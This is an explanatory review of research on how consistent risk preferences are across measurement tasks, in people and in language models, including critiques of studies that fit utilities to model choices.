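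These effects are hard to attribute to random error, since they recur on repetition and point the same way for many people, but they could still be mistakes. To check, Holzmeister and Stefan asked the students right after each task how risky their decision had been. Someone with one fixed attitude who was unaware of choosing inconsistently should have rated all four decisions about equally risky. Instead, students on average rated their decisions as riskier in the tasks where the estimated r was lower. The estimates were 0.84 for the certainty-equivalent list, 0.63 for the bomb task, 0.60 for the Holt and Laury list and 0.39 for the single choice among lotteries. Students who were better with numbers, or who understood the tasks better, were no more consistent than the others.

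Holzmeister and Stefan infer that people deliberately take different amounts of risk in different tasks. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because a student who chose carelessly could still see on the next screen that the decision was risky. But the ratings do make it harder to believe that people thought they were taking the same risk each time. Crosetto raises the possibility that choices reflect both people's attitude to risk and their perception of how much risk there is. If misperception alone explained the different choices, people would have adjusted them until the risks looked equal, and the ratings would not have differed as they did.

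### Different preferences for different settings

A person may be cautious with money but reckless on a mountain. The pooled data provide good evidence that risk preferences vary in this way between areas of life. In the analysis by Bagaïni and colleagues, whether two measures concerned the same area, such as smoking, driving or investment, explained 11.2% of the variation in how well they agreed, compared with 7.5% for whether they used the same kind of measurement.

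Differences in setting explain less about the laboratory tasks, because a price list and a bomb task both involve modest sums of money. One might still feel like investing and the other like gambling, but Holzmeister and Stefan found no evidence that this explains why scores differ between tasks. They asked students whether each task reminded them of investment, gambling or insurance, and students were no more consistent across tasks they had put in the same category. The test was crude, because it offered only three categories.

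### When a price contradicts a choice

In preference reversals, the way people are asked changes which of two options they rank higher. The casino players who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other repeated a pattern that Lichtenstein and Slovic had reported in 1971. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, 173 students chose between pairs of bets and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest sum, and the other was a long shot at a larger one. Of the students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the likelier bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and random error alone would not produce such a one-sided pattern.

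Economists had reason to be suspicious of preference reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), Grether and Plott listed thirteen possible explanations, most of which would have made the effect irrelevant to economics. Perhaps the students had too little at stake, or had asked for too high a price out of bargaining habit. Another possible explanation was that the experimenters were psychologists, whom students might expect to deceive them.

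Grether and Plott tried to rule out these explanations one by one. In one of their pairs, the likelier bet gave 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the long shot gave 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. The average payoffs were almost identical, at $3.86 and $3.85. To discourage bargaining, they drew a random offer for the bet and let the participant sell at that offer if it was at least as high as the stated price, so overstating a price could only lose the participant a good sale. They also asked some participants what amount of money was just as good as the bet, without mentioning a sale. The reversals persisted. Participants who played for real money priced the long shot higher in about 70% of the cases where they chose the likelier bet, and priced the likelier bet higher in about 13% of the cases where they chose the long shot.

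Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman showed experimentally where the contradiction arises. Suppose a participant chooses the likelier bet over the long shot, but prices the likelier bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. The researchers take a sum between the two prices, say $4, and offer it as an alternative to each bet. If the prices were right, the participant would prefer the long shot to $4, and $4 to the likelier bet. Together, the two choices have four possible results.

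| $4 or the long shot? | $4 or the likelier bet? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $4 | The choices go round in a circle | 10% |
| $4 | $4 | The price of the long shot was too high | about 66% |
| Long shot | Likelier bet | The price of the likelier bet was too low | about 6% |
| $4 | Likelier bet | Both prices were wrong | about 18% |

Calling a price "too high" or "too low" treats the choices as the standard, but the prices could equally be the standard. Either way, the two methods give different orderings when they should give the same one, and in most of these cases the choices do not contradict one another.

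Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attribute the high prices to compatibility. A price is an amount of money, so people naming one focus more on the amounts they could win and less on the odds. The same kind of reversal appeared when they replaced the bets with payments that were certain but delayed. People tended to choose the earlier, smaller payment but put a higher price on the later, larger one. These payments involved no gamble, so attitudes to risk alone can't explain the reversals.

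In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), Shubatt and Yang offer a more recent explanation, based on how hard the options are to compare. They propose that people make more mistakes when each option is much better than the other in some respect, and fewer when the options are similar or one is better in every way or close to it. A 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 is easy to price because it is close to a sure $4. The long shot is harder to price because it is not close to any sure amount, so someone who is unsure may settle for a figure towards the middle of the possible range. The middle here is over $7, far above the average payoff of $3.85, so the person would price the long shot too high even without giving special weight to money.

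The complexity explanation predicts that reversals will shrink when the long shot becomes easier to value, while the compatibility explanation predicts that they will persist as long as people have to answer in dollars. The complexity explanation also leaves more room for a stable preference underneath the mistakes, whereas compatibility suggests that the question partly determines what people weigh and how much.

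### Preferences formed on the spot

Pedroni and colleagues reached a conclusion close to Slovic's, that people may construct a preference when a task requires one. Their main evidence was that participants used different decision strategies in different tasks. Someone who weighs the chance of losing everything in one task but compares the largest prizes in another can make different choices in the two.

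On this view, consistent answers within one task may not mean much. Loomes and Pogrebna compared price lists, rankings of lotteries and the division of a budget between risky claims, and found that answers varied more as the questions became less alike. Some people were highly consistent within one type of task, but Loomes and Pogrebna warn that they may be unsure what they want and use a rule of thumb that gives them an answer in that task but doesn't help in the next.

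Construction, the claim that tasks shape preferences, is hard to test because almost any pattern of disagreement fits it unless the theory also predicts which task will make people look more cautious. Compatibility makes that prediction for prices and choices. The conflicting results about sure amounts show that no theory yet makes it for risk tasks in general.

### Questionnaires and the general factor

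Frey and colleagues also asked people about themselves, using 22 scores from questionnaires with items such as "Are you generally a risk-taking person?" and eight reports of how often they did things such as smoking, gambling and drinking. The questionnaire scores correlated on average at 0.20 with one another and 0.13 with the reported activities, but only 0.06 with the behavioural tasks.

To look for a general trait, the researchers fitted a bifactor model, which divides the variation in each measure into a part shared with measures of every kind, a part shared with a few related measures, and a remainder. A similar analysis underlies the idea of general intelligence. They found a general factor of risk preference, which they called R, and narrower factors for areas such as health, finance and recreation. Together, the factors explained 31% of the variation in the measures, and R accounted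 for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. R explained much of the variation in many questionnaire scores and reported activities, but almost none in the behavioural tasks.

R was also stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sessions for the 109 people who returned after six months. One of the narrower factors, which covered choices among lotteries, helps test the error explanation. If each lottery task measured a stable attitude with a lot of noise, combining several tasks should have cancelled much of the noise and produced a steadier score. But the combined factor was hardly more stable than the separate tasks.

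The larger dataset collected by Bagaïni and colleagues shows the same divide. Reliability was 0.61 for self-described willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reported activities and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. This is surprising because longer measures are normally more reliable, and most of the self-reports were a single question, while the behavioural tasks usually combined many choices. Self-descriptions also agreed better with each other (average correlation 0.41) than behavioural tasks did (0.20). Correlations between different kinds of measure were about 0.1 or lower. Correcting for the measures' limited reliability raises a correlation of 0.1 between a task and a self-description to only about 0.26.

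Questionnaires could agree with one another simply because someone who thinks of herself as adventurous may give adventurous answers to all of them, whatever she does in life. Bokern and colleagues could check this in the Dutch study by linking the answers to official records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment. Every self-rating was related to at least six of the seven kinds of real behaviour they examined, while each paid task was related to at most three. After correction for error, people who scored one standard deviation higher on willingness to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to own investments. However, people may call themselves risk-takers because they own shares.

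General questions are also limited predictors. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* separated people's attraction to risk from how often they took risks, and found that general risk preference did not predict that frequency well. Bagaïni and colleagues also doubt that questionnaires, reported activities and tasks all measure one coherent thing, even though the first two are fairly stable over time.

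### What economists and psychologists still dispute

Economists have traditionally trusted paid choices more than self-descriptions, because people lose nothing by answering a questionnaire falsely. Psychologists have been more willing to believe that people know something about themselves. A person answering a general question can draw on years of memories, while a person filling in a price list spends only a few minutes on unfamiliar gambles. Frey and colleagues suggest that behavioural tasks may be poor measures of a general trait but good tools for studying how people respond to a particular way of presenting risks.

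The two disciplines are no longer clearly on opposite sides. Bokern and colleagues are mostly economists, and their results favour self-ratings. They also quote a review in which the economist Daniel Friedman and colleagues ask whether, after almost seventy years of attempts, "the failure to find stable results *is* the result." Others think it is too early to give up on the tasks. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv's results suggest that much of the apparent disagreement between scores would disappear if experimenters measured everything twice. The payments in most experiments may also have been too small to make people think hard.

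More data of the same kind won't solve the problem behind these disagreements. Holzmeister and Stefan point out that testing whether preferences are stable across tasks requires assuming procedure invariance, and vice versa, so when a person's scores differ, either assumption could be false. Repeating each task many times would at least show how much of the difference is noise, but people get tired and remember their earlier answers. Csermely and Rabas repeated only three of their nine lists because they feared that repeating more would exhaust the participants.

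## Language models given several risk tasks

A language model doesn't get tired, and in a fresh session it has no record of its earlier answers, so researchers can ask it the same question a hundred times and average out most of the random error that affects a person's score. If the averages are still inconsistent across tasks, random error is unlikely to be the reason.

### Fifty models and five tasks

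Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five risk tasks, repeated each task 100 times, and concluded that each model has a stable "risk persona" across tasks and sums of money. The paper, for the American Economic Association's 2026 conference, grew out of their *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), which tested 30 models, mainly with two methods. *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2024) also inferred a stable risk trait, but only from repeated rounds of one 50-item questionnaire, which can't show whether a different task would give the same result.

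Two of the five tasks ask for a self-description: the model calls itself risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and it rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The other three ask for a choice:

- The model has $10 and can stake any part of it on a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake.
- It picks one of six lotteries with even odds, ranging from a certain 28 to a gamble between 2 and 70.
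- It divides $100 between a stock index fund and Treasury bonds, on a scale from 0 (all bonds) to 10 (all stocks).

The models date from January 2025 or earlier. Their averages show how differently one model can come out.

| Model | Describes itself as | Willingness (0–10) | Bet ($0–10) | Lottery (1–6) | Index fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RakutenAI-7B-chat | neutral | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
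| Gemma 2 9B | averse | 6.4 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | mostly neutral | 5.3 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | averse | 0.0 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| sea-lion-7b-instruct | loving | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Average of all 50 | | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 5.9 |

RakutenAI's model gave the same answer all 100 times in each task, so its answers were as stable as possible. It staked less on the bet than almost any other model and put more into the index fund than all but one. Only sea-lion looks like a risk-taker in every task.

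The paper doesn't report correlations between the tasks, but its table of averages is enough to calculate them. Across the 50 models, the bet and the index fund correlate at 0.31, the lottery and the index fund at 0.22, and the bet and the lottery at −0.06. The willingness rating correlates with the index fund at 0.23, with the bet at 0.08 and with the lottery at 0.04. Only the correlation between the bet and the index fund passes the usual significance test, which requires about 0.28 with 50 models. The correlations are no higher than those found in people.

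Measurement error explains part of the disagreement for people, but very little of it for these models. A typical model's stake varied by about $2 from one answer to the next, so the average of 100 answers is uncertain by about 20 cents. The averages of different models typically differ by about $2. But each task had only one wording, so any quirk in that wording affects all 100 answers in the same way.

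The bet's wording is ambiguous. If "win two and a half times" means a profit on top of the returned stake, each dollar gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should stake all $10. If it means the total paid back, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and the model should stake nothing. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, staked $4.10 on average with a standard deviation of $4.85. For amounts between $0 and $10, a spread that wide is possible only if nearly all the answers were close to $0 or $10. The average may well come from risk-neutral calculations on both readings of the bet rather than from moderate caution. Two smaller models, chatglm2-6b and yi-6b-chat, have spreads so wide that some of their stakes must have been more than the $10 they had.

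The lottery task may measure a model's tendency to choose a particular letter. The model chatglm-6b chose option A, a guaranteed 28, every time, yet put 7.4 out of 10 into the index fund. Ouyang and colleagues mention shuffling the answers to the self-description question but not the lottery options, so we can't tell from the score whether the model is extremely cautious or just tends to answer A.

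The paper's evidence of consistency across tasks is a set of regressions on the models' self-descriptions. Models that more often called themselves risk-averse chose safer lotteries and put less into the index fund, and models that more often called themselves risk-loving staked more on the bet. In each of the three tasks, only one of the two labels made a significant difference, so the models' attitudes to risk are consistent across tasks, but only weakly. One of the paper's experiments also counts against a single attitude behind all the scores. After Ouyang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B further on examples of helpful answers, its lottery score fell from 4.5 to 2.0, while its index fund score rose from 5.8 to 6.9.

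### Separating belief from decision

A model that invests little may dislike risk, or it may think the market is dangerous. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* by asking for both a decision and a danger rating from 0 to 100. They gave three tasks to six models and 100 people.

In the drone task, the player steers across a grid of 10 rows and 20 columns with walls and a hidden wind that displaces the drone, then rates the danger after the flight. The decision score compares how often the player moved up or down with how often it moved forward while the wind was blowing, and more forward movement counts as bolder. In the triage task, the player watches a simulated patient's vital signs for 9 to 12 steps, rates the danger and assigns one of five levels of urgency. In the investment task, the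 player sees 60 steps of price history for three assets, rates the market's danger and divides the money among them.

Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). For each model they then fitted an ordered logit, a formula that gives the probability of each category at a given danger rating. If x is the rating divided by 100 and Y is the category, then

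P(Y ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₖ − βx))), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4.

The four thresholds θₖ set how bold the model is overall, and β sets how strongly its decisions respond to danger. When β is negative, higher danger ratings make the cautious categories more likely. The risk-attitude score is the expected category averaged over x from 0 to 1. For example, if the thresholds are −4, −2, 0 and 2, and β is −4, the expected category falls from 3.5 at no danger to 1.6 at maximum danger, and the score is about 2.5.

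Most of the models were stable when they faced identical conditions 30 times. Among trials with similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time. Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time overall and only 66% of the time in triage. Sun and colleagues then ran 100 varied trials of each task per model and ranked the models from most cautious (1) to boldest (6).

| Rank | Drone | Triage | Investment |
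|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 | Grok 4 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max | Qwen3 Max |
| 6 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 |

Without Grok, the order is the same in all three tasks, and the paper's headline claim of rank stability depends on leaving Grok out. Sun and colleagues compare two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. Six models make 15 pairs. The drone and triage rankings have the ten pairs without Grok in the same order and the five pairs with Grok in opposite order, so tau is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. It is also 0.33 between drone and investment, and 1 between triage and investment. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all three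 rankings, is 1.00 for the five models without Grok (p = 0.017). With Grok included, W drops to 0.62, with a p-value of about 0.10 by the same approximation.

Dropping a model that doesn't fit after seeing the results is usually a bad sign, but luck is not a convincing explanation for why the other five rank in the same order in all three tasks. If the orders were random, five given models would do so once in 14,400 tries. Allowing for a free choice of which model to drop raises that to at most 6 in 14,400.

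Six models provide much weaker evidence about models in general. Even if the six were a random sample, which they aren't, one exception among them would be compatible with a true share of exceptions from under 1% to over 60%. A tau between two rankings of six has to reach 0.87 to pass the usual significance test, so a study of this size would usually miss moderate agreement. Rankings also ignore how far apart the scores are, so two models with nearly equal scores count as much as two at opposite ends of the scale.

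It is also unclear whether the shared order reflects attitudes to risk. Suppose two models see the same prices and make the same investment, but one rates the danger at 70 out of 100 and the other at 50. The first gets the bolder score because it invested as much despite reporting more danger. A model that habitually gives high ratings would therefore look bold in all three tasks. Separating belief from decision removes one ambiguity, but it makes the score depend on how each model uses the 100-point scale.

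The drone score may have little to do with caution. In the paper's description, the wind pushes the drone horizontally, along the line to the goal, so a move up or down may be a detour around a wall. This could be why Grok's rank changed so much in that task, but it also makes the agreement among the other five models harder to explain.

The six models' scores fell within a narrow part of the range that the 100 people covered. Sun and colleagues think that training models on human feedback averages away human diversity. That may be so, but six scores will usually span a narrower range than a hundred, and people had at most 15 minutes per task, so their scores probably contain more noise. The paper doesn't report whether the same people kept their rank from task to task, which would be a more useful comparison.

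### Odds in words and odds in a history

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, kept the choices the same and changed how the models learned the odds. They gave 20 models three basic pairs of options in many variations. In one version the prompt states the odds, for example a 70% chance of $100. In the other it lists 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, and the model has to work out the odds. Each model answered every variation ten times, and 360 people answered the same questions.

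Ge and colleagues compared each model with an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. For each model, they correlated how often it picked an option in each variation with what this chooser would do. Leading reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, scored between 0.86 and 1. Leading conversational models, which answer more directly, scored below 0.5, and people scored 0.14. People scored low partly because Ge and colleagues picked options that tend to lead people away from the higher average payoff. No leading model closely resembled people, and the nearest, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.42.

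When a history of payoffs replaced the stated odds, every leading model moved away from choosing the option with the higher average payoff and towards the human pattern. The shift was mostly modest for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. The same change moved people closer to choosing the higher average. Some of the models' shift may be sensible, because a short history can misrepresent the true odds. In the paper's example, $100 appears in 15 of 20 payoffs, which suggests odds of 75% when the true odds are 70%. A model that calculates perfectly from such a sample will sometimes choose the option with the lower true average. Many models did come closer to choosing the higher average with 100 payoffs than with 20.

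Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. Its parameter σ measures attitude to risk, with 1 meaning neutral and higher values meaning risk-seeking. GPT-5.1's σ rose from 0.87 with stated odds to 1.01 with histories, and GPT-4.1's rose from 0.79 to 1.53. The fit also suggests that GPT-4.1 chose almost at random between gains when it saw histories. If so, its σ of 1.53 is little evidence that it became risk-seeking. The estimates also depend heavily on the formula. People's σ with stated odds was 0.87 in one version of the theory and 0.04 in another, which would mean extreme caution. Both versions described the same choices about equally well. Ge and colleagues advise against reading the parameters as precise estimates.

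The reasoning models would probably do well in a test of consistency across tasks. A model that always takes the option with the higher average payoff makes four safe choices on Holt and Laury's list and collects 50 boxes in the bomb task. But the leading reasoning models resembled each other, with correlations above 0.8. A trait has to differ between models, and if they all do the same arithmetic, agreement between tasks shows only that they can do arithmetic. The 50 models in the earlier study were mostly conversational and varied more, so a trait had a better chance of showing up in the correlations, but it hardly did.

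### Tests that nobody seems to have run

No study appears to have given language models the bomb task, though one could easily have been missed in such a fast-growing literature. The closest is *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which uses a card task and a balloon task. In the card task, the model is shown 32 face-down cards and told how many are loss cards. Each gain card adds points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. The model says in advance how many cards it will turn over, much as a player in the bomb task says how many boxes to collect. In the balloon task, it chooses a number of pumps before the inflation starts. The study intervenes on the models' internal activity to test whether a single change raises the number of cards, the number of pumps and the models' self-ratings together. This tests for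 a common cause more directly than a correlation between scores would.

*CogBench* (2024) had already adapted the balloon task, with three kinds of balloon whose chance of bursting at the first pump was 1 in 8, 1 in 32 or 1 in 128. The model has to learn from experience which kind is which, so its score reflects both learning and attitude to risk.

There also seems to be no published test of whether models reverse their preferences between choosing and pricing, as people do. A researcher could run one cheaply by repeating the experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman on a model, with a separate session for each question. It would be useful to add a method from *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, in which Shubatt and Yang had people value lotteries both in dollars and in chances of winning $24. Changing the scale changes how easy each lottery is to compare with it. A model that prices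 every lottery at its average payoff would show no reversals, so conversational models are the more interesting subjects.

### Famous experiments and imaginary money

The models' training data probably includes descriptions of many of these tasks and of how people usually respond to them. A model that recognises the tasks could therefore give consistent answers without having a stable risk preference. It might answer cautiously in every task by drawing on the finding that most people are risk-averse, or give risk-neutral answers by drawing on the textbook solution. If it recognises only some of the tasks, its answers could differ between tasks even if its underlying preference is stable.

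Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of survey respondents from four cities and had the models answer as those people. Both models gave more risk-averse answers than the real respondents. In Nanjing, the survey used Holt and Laury's four prizes unchanged. The models' caution could come from stereotypes of the respondents, memorized published results or risk aversion of their own, and the role-play makes the last especially hard to isolate.

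Ge and colleagues tried to avoid memorised answers by writing options that resemble the classic ones without copying them. Ouyang and colleagues stayed close to the published designs. The tasks by Sun and colleagues are mostly new, but the triage task uses a real clinical urgency scale, so a model's answers may reflect medical guidelines in its training data instead of an attitude to risk.

Changing one prize in Holt and Laury's well-known list could show whether a model is recalling it. If the top prize in Option B were $2.60 instead of $3.85, a risk-neutral chooser would make seven safe choices instead of four. A model that responds to the prizes should therefore switch later, whatever its attitude to risk, but one recalling where people usually switch might still do so at the original row.

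The lack of real payment is harder to fix. The models in these studies kept none of the money, and the penalties in the triage task had no effect on them. Experimenters can give people the same task with real and imaginary money and measure the difference, as Holt and Laury did, but there is no obvious way to pay a model for such a comparison. Training may also have rewarded the model for solving numerical problems correctly. If so, it could treat a lottery as a calculation with a correct answer, and the size of the prize would matter only as a number in that calculation.

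## Fitting a utility to a model's choices

A model can use arithmetic to choose between two lotteries, but not between a kayak and a horse. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes like these from a list of 500, which also included a fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. They then looked for a set of utilities, one number per outcome, that would account for all of a model's choices. Their claim that such utilities exist, and become more coherent in more capable models, started much of the current dispute.

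### From answers to numbers

Three of the outcomes are receiving a kayak, a horse and a cloud storage account. The researcher presents two of them as Option A and Option B, asks which the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. To compare the kayak with the horse, the researcher asks ten times with each as Option A. If the model picks the kayak ten times when it is Option A and six times when it is Option B, it has picked the kayak 16 times out of 20, a choice probability of 80%.

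Averaging over both orders of the options cancels a bias toward answering "A", but it also hides the bias. A model that always answered "A" would score 50% on every pair, the same as an indifferent model.

The next step turns probabilities into distances. The simplest formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the formula then puts the kayak ln 4, or about 1.39, above the horse. Mazeika and colleagues used a close relative, the Thurstone model, in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and the chooser takes whichever outcome happens to be higher at that moment:

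P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Each outcome has its own variance because the model's choices may be less consistent for some outcomes than for others.

Suppose the model also picks the horse over the storage account 80% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the kayak's utility is then 2.77 higher than the storage account's, so the model should pick the kayak over the storage account 94% of the time. The researcher can test the fit by making this prediction before looking at the model's answers for that held-out pair. If the model picks the kayak 95% of the time, the prediction holds for a pair that wasn't used in the fit. If it picks the kayak only 40% of the time, its choices form a cycle, because it usually picks the kayak over the horse, the horse over the storage account, and the storage account over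 the kayak.

To fit all three pairs together, a program searches for the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. Only the differences between utilities matter, so the horse's utility can stay at 0.

| Pair | Consistent choices | Fitted | Choices with a cycle | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak over horse | 80% | 81% | 80% | 57% |
| Horse over storage account | 80% | 81% | 80% | 57% |
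| Kayak over storage account | 95% | 94% | 40% | 63% |

The consistent choices give utilities of 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The cyclic choices give 0.27, 0 and −0.27, which is also a ranking with the kayak first. The cycle can't be detected from the utilities alone, only by comparing the predictions with the choices. The predictions are much too weak for two pairs and have the wrong winner for the third.

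### Coherence and scale

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about each one 20 times. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues used about 9,000 pairs per model. They started with random pairs, fitted utilities, and then favoured pairs of outcomes that had close utilities and had appeared in few questions so far. They refitted the utilities after each batch of answers.

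They tested 23 models, 18 of them with open weights, and scored each fit by how often the model favoured the higher-utility outcome in held-out pairs. The fit for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 92.0% accurate, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o was also decisive, giving its favoured answer 90.3% of the time on average. The random program reached 58.7% on that measure because twenty random answers seldom split evenly.

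Cycles became rarer in more capable models. If each choice were a coin flip, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. Accuracy on held-out pairs also rose, and its correlation with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 0.76. The paper describes this as coherence emerging "with scale", but MMLU measures capability rather than parameter count.

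Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of a lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the lottery's expected utility. The gap was also smaller in more capable models, as measured by exam scores, even when the model had to judge the odds itself, as with the candidates in an election. In the larger of three Llama models, a linear formula could predict the utilities from the model's internal activity. This makes it less likely that the utilities are only a by-product of the fitting, though it doesn't prove that the model uses that activity to choose.

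Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The evidence for an ordering is good, but 92% accuracy may be easier to reach than it sounds. Any assistant that has learned to sound decent will prefer less poverty to an asteroid impact, and a list this varied contains many such one-sided pairs. Accuracy on close pairs would better measure how fine the ordering is. Models' utilities also became more alike as the models became more capable, so even a coherent utility may not distinguish one model from another.

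Mazeika and colleagues note that comparisons between models are imperfect because the utility a model gives an outcome depends on what it already believes. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may give little utility to learning that it has been.

Their best-known result converts utilities into exchange rates. For lives in each country, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives, and looked for numbers with equal utility. GPT-4o came out as willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the two curves have the same slope a, a rate of ten to one means that the difference in b between the countries equals a × ln 10, the gain from saving ten times as many people. A model that barely responds to the number of lives has a small a, and then even a slight tilt towards one country produces a shocking exchange rate. The ranking of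 countries may be real, but the size of the rate depends heavily on how the model handles large numbers.

### Scores as utilities

Fitting a Thurstone or Bradley–Terry model means assuming a particular kind of randomness in the choices. Buchanan and Foster show that no such assumption is necessary when a model answers with a single token. Softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities, is already a random utility model, in which each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part:

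U(i) = u(i) + τε(i).

Here u(i) is the score of token i and τ is the temperature. The noise terms ε(i) are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a draw below z is exp(−exp(−z)). Picking the token with the highest U selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.

The proof takes only a few steps. Fix the noise of token i and write t = exp(−ε(i)). The chance that another token j ends up lower is exp(−t × exp((u(j) − u(i))/τ)). Multiplying these chances together and averaging over all values of t gives

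P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σ exp((u(j) − u(i))/τ),

and 1/K is the softmax formula. If only the answers "A" and "B" are in play, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities u/τ. An economist studying people has to infer the utilities from their choices, whereas anyone with access to an open-weight model can read them off directly.

The identity holds for any scores, including those that decide between "the" and "a" in the middle of a sentence, so it doesn't prove that the model has preferences about the things it is choosing between. The utilities belong to tokens in one prompt. If a model answers "A" to everything, the token "A" has a high utility in every prompt and the identity still holds. Scores within one prompt also can't form a cycle, because they are numbers. A preference between portfolios requires scores from many separate prompts to be consistent with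 each other, and that has to be tested.

### Six diagnostics on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster ran such a test with portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. They checked six properties:

- completeness: the model puts its probability on the labels it was offered;
- reflexivity: it splits its probability evenly between identical portfolios;
- monotonicity: it favours a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk;
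- continuity: as a portfolio gradually improves from worse than a reference portfolio to better, the model passes through indifference;
- transitivity: its choices from separate pairs don't form cycles;
- independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins them.

For the last four, they corrected for position by asking each question again with the portfolios swapped. Suppose "A" scores 3 points more than "B" in the first order and 1 point less after the swap. Half the difference between 3 and −1, which is 2 points, measures the preference for the portfolio first labeled "A", and half their sum, 1 point, measures the habit of saying "A".

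All twelve models scored a perfect 1 on both continuity and monotonicity. The table gives their other scores and an estimate of risk aversion, β.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
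| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
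| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

The transitivity score is the share of cases in which a model that chose X over Y and Y over Z also chose X over Z, so random answers would score 0.5. Eleven models scored above 0.95. Claude 4.5 Haiku chose Z over X in about one case in seven, a score of about 0.86, although the paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score.

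The independence score is 2 / (1 + exp|D|), where D is the change in the log odds when the third portfolio appears. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to about a fifteenfold change. Such a change often doesn't affect the choice, because a model that favours a portfolio by 1,000 to 1 will still choose it when the odds fall to 65 to 1. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

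They suggest that sensitivity to position also causes the failures of independence, since Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 (14B) do badly on both. Across all twelve models, however, the two scores correlate at only 0.24. This may be partly because some models' scores respond much more strongly to the portfolios than others'. Gemma 4's respond about forty times as strongly as those of Llama 3.1 (8B), so the same proportional disturbance lowers its result on this index far more. Llama's high score may mean only that its preferences are weak.

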